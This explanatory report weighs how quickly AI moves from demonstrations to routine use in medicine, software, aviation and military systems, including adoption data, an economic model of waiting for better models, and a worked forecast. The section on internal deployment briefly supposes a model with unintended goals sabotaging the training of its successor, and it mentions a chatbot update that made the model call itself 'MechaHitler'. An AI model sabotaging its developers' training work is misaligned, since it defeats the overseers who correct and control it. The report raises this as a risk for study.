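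Certification still applies in medicine, and a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why it is needed. The tool, built by the hospital record software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to spot sepsis that doctors were already treating. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give this example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

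Aviation regulators have no agreed way to approve a neural network for the most critical tasks. The US armed forces approve their own equipment, so testing is the main cause of delay for weapons. Commanders can shorten this delay by accepting an unreliable system, as they did with the Predator.

Approval rules apply more to products than to what professionals do with a general chatbot. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The two figures are too far apart to be measures of the same behavior. Either way, doctors can consult a model years before any regulator approves one to make diagnoses.

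Private firms make their own spending decisions instead of going through the Pentagon's budget process. A manager can buy a chatbot subscription in an afternoon, so small purchases avoid the two-year budget lead time. Connecting a model to a company's records and reorganizing work around it costs far more.

In AI deployment, work habits play the role of doctrine and may be the bigger obstacle. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon 2026) reports that almost 90 percent of companies use AI but just 6 percent see results, and attributes this to the way companies are organized. The 6 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. The study estimated that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent,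 though use has grown since then.

Demonstrations can still be much easier than the job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks with answers that a computer can check and open-ended ones. Forecasters should be most careful with demonstrations of checkable tasks, because developers can let a model practice them millions of times.

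### Electricity and the slow case

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, even if models keep improving quickly. They distinguish the invention of a method from innovation, which turns the method into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and diffusion through society may require new laws and new kinds of organization.

Each stage can only go so fast, and developers often need experience from later stages to improve the product. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after a few hours of playing against itself, which was possible because its mistakes harmed nobody. Driverless cars took more than two decades because developers could add cars and move to harder roads only as fast as safety allowed.

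The main precedent is electricity, a general-purpose technology. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) defines a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has many different uses across the economy, and needs changes in other technologies before it can deliver its full benefits. Screws don't qualify because they do only one job, even though they are used everywhere.

Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of production. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits barely showed in productivity statistics.

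Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces absorb general-purpose technologies in the same slow way, and that forces backed by a strong civilian industry gain the most. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its forces could not take full advantage of electrification. If this theory is right, Project Maven's quick start is weak evidence of when AI will have changed most military units.

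The 40 years for electricity include the time spent building power stations, wiring factories and reorganizing work. Only the reorganization clearly applies to AI, and nobody knows how much of the delay it caused. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but disputes that AI must therefore resemble earlier technologies.

AI researchers also expect a long gap between capability and deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two median answers from a 2023 survey. Respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labor, which also requires deployment, only by 2116. This 69-year gap is weak evidence about the true delay, because the estimate for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey,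 and changing the question's framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

### Bold adopters and the fast case

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters will determine the pace of deployment. A hospital may take months to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can already ask a chatbot what a treatment plan is missing. People can use a general model much as they would a human assistant, so a lawyer can consult one like a paralegal without reorganizing the office.

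The group cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used it daily or several times a week. It also doubts that fear of mistakes will hold companies back from deploying AI. In 2025 an untested update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owner took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it.

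Competition could add to the pressure to deploy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that cautious organizations might be outcompeted by startups, lightly regulated countries or companies willing to ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, regulation and customers' own caution to limit this effect in dangerous work.

They also object to using access to AI as a measure of how fast it is being adopted, writing in their newsletter that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had apparently grown only to 200 million a year later.

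Those numbers are old, and far more people use AI now. The fast case has been more accurate about access and occasional use. Software companies have also redesigned work quickly, but evidence from hospitals and ordinary offices still favors the slow case for that kind of change.

### AI that does its own integration

Companies adopting earlier technologies had to rearrange jobs around the machines. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that AI will instead adapt to the job. A coding agent can already read a manual, convert old records and write the software that connects one system to another. If agents become good enough at this, they could remove one of the most common delays in the earlier cases.

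How much time AI saves depends on what else is causing the delay. Fitting Auto GCAS into the F-16's software took four of the 16 years before the system's first regular use. If AI had done that step in one year, it would have saved three years, while starting the program in 1999 would have saved eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two other reasons for doubt. Much of what an organization knows is in employees' heads, where models can't access it. And the slowest step in a process is often one that AI can't speed up, because a law or an outside body controls it. They point out that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious.

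Models can learn some unwritten knowledge by watching people work and asking them questions, so this obstacle should shrink. The need for permission is harder to remove. An agent may write code that connects to a hospital's patient records in an hour and then wait six months for the hospital to grant it access.

### Cheaper proofs

AI is also greatly reducing the work needed to prove that software is safe. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test checks only the inputs someone tries. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

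In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude produced it in 11 days, working largely on its own. Mathematicians had been pursuing the same goal in a project that began in 2024. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote these proofs in a project with the company Theorem, and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

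People can rely on such proofs without trusting the model that wrote them. As Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025), a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so the model has to try again. A valid proof covers every input, so it avoids the problem that made automatic landing hard to certify by testing.

However, the proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, so a program proved never to crash can still recommend the wrong dose of a drug. In the 123 libraries, Claude proved that 239 test programs would finish without a crash or memory error. The result holds for inputs under 64 megabytes on a simplified model of one type of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

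Proofs that are easy to produce should therefore speed up approval of the conventional software around an AI model, such as a monitor that switches to a backup when something looks wrong. They would help much less with approval of the model's own judgment, because a tumor is as hard to define precisely as a runway. Regulators also have to agree to accept the proofs.

### Models that improve while users adapt

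Developers now release better AI models several times a year, while a hospital or ministry may take years to adopt one. The deployment lag for a new model can be shorter where organizations have already adopted earlier AI tools. Better coding agents, for example, reached companies that had already adopted simpler tools and could use the agents at once.

Rapid improvement can also lengthen the lag between capability and deployment when users need evidence. The MASAI mammography trial took almost five years and tested a network that predates ChatGPT. If every new version needs a fresh trial, doctors must either use an old version or wait for the new one to be tested. The European aviation regulator plans to exclude networks that keep learning in service, which would create a similar choice.

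A demonstrated model will usually be obsolete by the time an organization is ready to use it, so a forecaster should estimate what models will be able to do by then.

### Waiting for the next model

A company may also delay buying because a better model is coming. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a small pilot or wait. Deploying brings immediate benefits, but the firm pays a large installation cost and may be stuck with an old design. A pilot brings no immediate income but teaches the firm how to use AI. If the firm runs a pilot or waits, it sees the next model before deciding whether to pay for full deployment.

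The expected value of deploying now is:

*Akm* − *I* + *δA*(*k* + *d*)[*m* + *ρ*(*M* − *m*)]

Here *A* is the importance of the task, *k* is the firm's skill with AI, *m* is the quality of today's model, and *M* is the expected quality of the next one. *I* is the installation cost, *d* is the skill gained by using the system, and *δ* discounts later income. The key term is *ρ*, the share of the improvement between the two models that the installed system can absorb without another full installation.

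The table gives some of Tewari's results. The units are arbitrary, and the highest number in each row marks the best choice.

| Expected quality of next model (today's is 1) | Share of improvement absorbed | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20 percent | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80 percent | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20 percent | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When the system absorbs only 20 percent of the improvement, faster expected progress makes deploying now worthwhile on its own, but it makes the pilot a far better choice. If the next model scores 1.8, a firm in this example should deploy immediately only if its system can absorb at least 48 percent of the improvement. If the next model scores 2.4, the system must be able to absorb at least 73 percent.

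The economic model's numbers are illustrative, so they are not estimates of how many months firms will wait. It also has only two dates, whereas firms can always wait for another AI model. It mostly leaves out competition, which gives firms a reason not to wait. Tewari cites an empirical study by Gandhi and colleagues, which found that firms more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. That reduction fits the theory but could have other causes.

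The incentive to wait for better models is strongest for expensive custom systems. A chatbot subscription costs little to start or cancel, so companies have no reason to delay one just because a better model is coming in a few months. Companies running many pilots may therefore be close to adopting AI in general but still years from redesigning their work around it.

### Why slow public adoption does not limit the risk from AI research

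Internal deployment, an AI developer's use of its own models in its own work, can begin as soon as a model is trained. The developer doesn't have to buy the model or persuade a regulator. Its staff are unusually good at using AI, and much of their work is writing code, which models do well. The AI Futures Project sees "no particular obstacle" to quick internal deployment.

This matters because the developer can use the model to build its successor. Researchers ask the model to write code, propose experiments and analyze results. If this speeds up their work, they get a better model sooner, and that model can help even more with the next one. This process, called recursive self-improvement, doesn't require hospitals or government offices to adopt AI.

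The limits on the speed of an AI laboratory's research are inside the laboratory. If models did half the research work in almost no time, the laboratory could work at most twice as fast, because the other half would still take people and experiments as long as before. If models did 80 percent, it could work up to five times as fast. In two years it could then make ten years of progress at the old pace, while a cautious bank was still finishing its pilot of a model released at the start of those two years.

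Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. This is true of diagnostic errors, since a model can't harm patients if no doctor uses it. But a company that uses a model internally has also deployed it. A model with goals its developers did not intend could sabotage the training of its successor, or thieves could steal a model far more capable than anything on sale. A company could also gain dangerous power over its rivals. None of these requires widespread public use, so slow adoption puts no upper limit on the risk.

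In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar point about misuse, noting that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption.

They reply in their newsletter that a model can't remove outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI just by improving its own design. Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers leading agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. This is useful evidence against the strongest claims about automated research, but it could be out of date within months. It also concerns the speed of self-improvement inside the laboratory, which public adoption doesn't determine.

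Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, now leaves more room for being wrong, defending the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still expects no laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work. He could be right about jobs even if the research itself became dangerous.

Public adoption figures therefore help little in forecasting this risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend that developers measure how much of their research AI does, because outsiders could otherwise only guess from indirect signs. They suggest that forecasters revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Developers have commercial reasons to keep such figures private, so forecasters may struggle to get the data they most need.

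### Government checks before release

The US government has begun to examine some models before their public release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system now exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

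For most forecasts the delay is small. Thirty days would have added less than 3 percent to the three years between ChatGPT's release and the Pentagon's general access to chatbots. If officials test a model while its developer is still doing its own tests, they may add no delay. A ban or a long dispute would matter much more. The June withdrawal shows that users can also lose a model after its release. The likelihood of such events is hard to estimate because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

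Writing before the order, Kapoor and Narayanan thought voluntary checks could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. Thirty days is enough to fix some software flaws, but not to replace old equipment in a hospital or power station.

A check on public release does not by itself stop a developer from using the model internally. If the check delays release by 30 days, the developer's own researchers get 30 more days with the model before most outsiders can use it. Slowing AI research would require rules on internal use or training.

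### A worked forecast in three settings

Suppose a company demonstrates a general-purpose model on 50 prepared cases in December 2026. In each case, the model reads a large mixture of records, requests any measurements it needs, works out what is happening and acts on its conclusion. It gets all 50 right, but by the 3/*n* rule it could still fail in as many as 6 percent of similar cases.

The same ability could be used to repair a company's software, diagnose hospital patients or control the weapons that defend a military base against drones. The forecast below is for first regular use, meaning at least one organization routinely lets the model act without a person approving each decision. Each cell gives fast, middle and slow estimates.

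| Step | Software repair (months) | Hospital diagnosis (years) | Drone defense (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, decision and money | 0 / 1 / 6 | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 0.5 / 3 / 9 |
| Integration | 1 / 4 / 12 | 0.5 / 1 / 3 | 0.5 / 3 / 6 |
| Testing and approval | 1 / 7 / 18 | 1.5 / 4 / 7 | 0.5 / 3 / 5 |
| Total | 2 / 12 / 36 | 2.5 / 6 / 12 | 1.5 / 9 / 20 |

The estimates are judgments based on the earlier cases. They assume that each step starts only after the previous one ends, and that AI research produces no sudden leap in capability that makes past experience useless. The fast total applies if every step goes well and the slow total if every step goes badly, so most outcomes should fall between them.

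For software, the middle estimate allows one month for a government check. Integration takes little time because many companies already have coding agents connected to their code. The estimate then allows seven months for managers to compare the model's repairs with their engineers' before letting it work alone. A failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable, because automated tests catch many bad repairs and engineers can undo others.

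A hospital that saw 200 patients a day could have 12 wrong diagnoses a day at the same failure rate. The forecast therefore includes a clinical trial and a regulator's approval, which together take four years in the middle estimate. That is a little less than the MASAI trial took, because many diagnoses prove right or wrong within weeks. The middle estimate depends on the regulator letting the company update the model without a new trial. If it doesn't, the slow estimate of seven years is more realistic.

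For drone defense, the middle estimate allows a year to find a sponsor and two more for the budget. The fast estimate assumes an urgent war and a powerful sponsor, and the slow one assumes a nine-year wait for a program, as with Auto GCAS. Integration is slow because the model has to work with radars, weapons and communications that several organizations own. Testers must also check how the model behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it.

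The next step is to compare these totals with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Copilot went on general sale a year after its preview, and coding agents took about two years to change work at many technology companies, so the median for software is 18 months. For the hospital, the closest cases are other systems that needed strong evidence of safety. Garmin's emergency landing system took six years from flight tests to approval, driverless taxis took 13 years and automatic landing took 15, so the median is 13 years. The median for seven military systems, from laser-guided bombs to the Air Force's combat drones, is six years, counting the two that are still unfinished.

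These classes are small and the cases differ from AI in many ways, so the forecast moves each middle total only a third of the way toward its class. For example, the hospital estimate rises from 6 years to 6 + (13 − 6)/3, or about 8.3 years. The range also widens where a past case falls outside it.

| Setting | Early | Middle | Late | Chance of no such use by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
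| Software repair | February 2027 | February 2028 | December 2029 | 5 percent |
| Hospital diagnosis | Mid-2029 | 2035 | 2041 | 25 percent |
| Drone defense | Late 2027 | Late 2034 | 2046 | 35 percent |

The dates apply only if the use happens at all. Hospitals may always want a doctor to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Armed forces may refuse to let a general-purpose model fire without human approval, and some developers may refuse to supply one for that purpose, as Anthropic did for fully autonomous weapons. The percentages in the last column are rough judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably double or halve them.

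The totals also depend on how much AI shortens integration, which is disputed. If the fast case were largely right and AI cut integration time by three-quarters, the middle totals before adjustment would fall from 12 months to 9 for software, from 6 years to 5.25 for the hospital, and from 9 years to 6.75 for drone defense. The hospital would save only nine months unless AI also shortened trials and approvals.

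Changing the level of use has a much larger effect. If a doctor reviews every diagnosis, doctors could begin using the model within weeks of its release, because they already consult chatbots. If an officer approves every shot, Project Maven is a closer precedent than the combat drones. Analysts were using Maven's software within a year of the project's start.
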